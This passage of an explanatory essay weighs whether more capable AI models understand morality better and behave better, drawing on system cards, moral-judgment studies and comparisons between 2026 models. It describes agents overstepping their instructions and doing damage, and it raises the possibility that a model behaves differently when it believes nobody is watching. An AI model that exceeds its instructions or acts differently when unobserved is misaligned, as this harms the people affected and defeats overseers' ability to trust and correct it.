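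Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. The company had already judged the risk from Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, to be very low. Yet the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the company as saying that the risk from Opus 5 is very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

A model can behave as well as an older one, or better, and still be riskier. Suppose that an old agent oversteps its instructions in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and does £100 of damage each time. A more capable agent oversteps in only 5, but does £1,000 of damage each time because it can reach more systems. The total damage rises from

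10 × £100 = £1,000 to 5 × £1,000 = £5,000.

The new agent's conduct has improved by half, but the expected harm has grown fivefold. Someone who hears only that it behaves better might give it access it shouldn't have.

Anthropic tests its own models, often with the help of other Claude models, and the tests change from one card to the next. Comparisons between models within a single card are therefore more reliable than long-term trends traced across cards. The cards also describe behaviour that Anthropic deliberately trained, so they can't show how an equally capable Claude model would behave without that training.

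### Better understanding and better conduct

The record gives reasonable support to the expectation that a more capable AI will understand morality better. The Moral Machine studies support it, although they cover only one kind of dilemma and treat average opinion as the standard. In blind comparisons, readers preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of students, and often its advice to a philosopher's, which suggests that the best models already understood morality well by 2024. The reasoning of the Hugging Face agents suggests that a system can have this understanding and still behave badly. How much further the understanding will improve is less certain, since GPT-4o was further from human judgments than GPT-4, and both Moral Machine studies predate the models released later in 2026.

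The support for expecting better conduct is much weaker. The more capable model behaved better in three of the five comparisons between 2026 models described above: Sonnet 5 against Sonnet 4.6, the Opus and Mythos models against Sonnet 5, and GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor. Five comparisons are far too few to establish a trend, and all rely on the developers' own tests. They fit the view that conduct depends largely on how a model was trained and what its developers rewarded, and that capability determines how much good or harm the model can do.

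None of this directly tests the expectation among participants in the British experiments that an AI's motivation would improve about two-thirds as much as its moral competence. A model might stay within its instructions because of something like concern for people, a habit learned in training or an expectation that someone is watching. These would look the same in most of the tests that developers now publish, but would lead to different behaviour once the model believed that nobody was watching.
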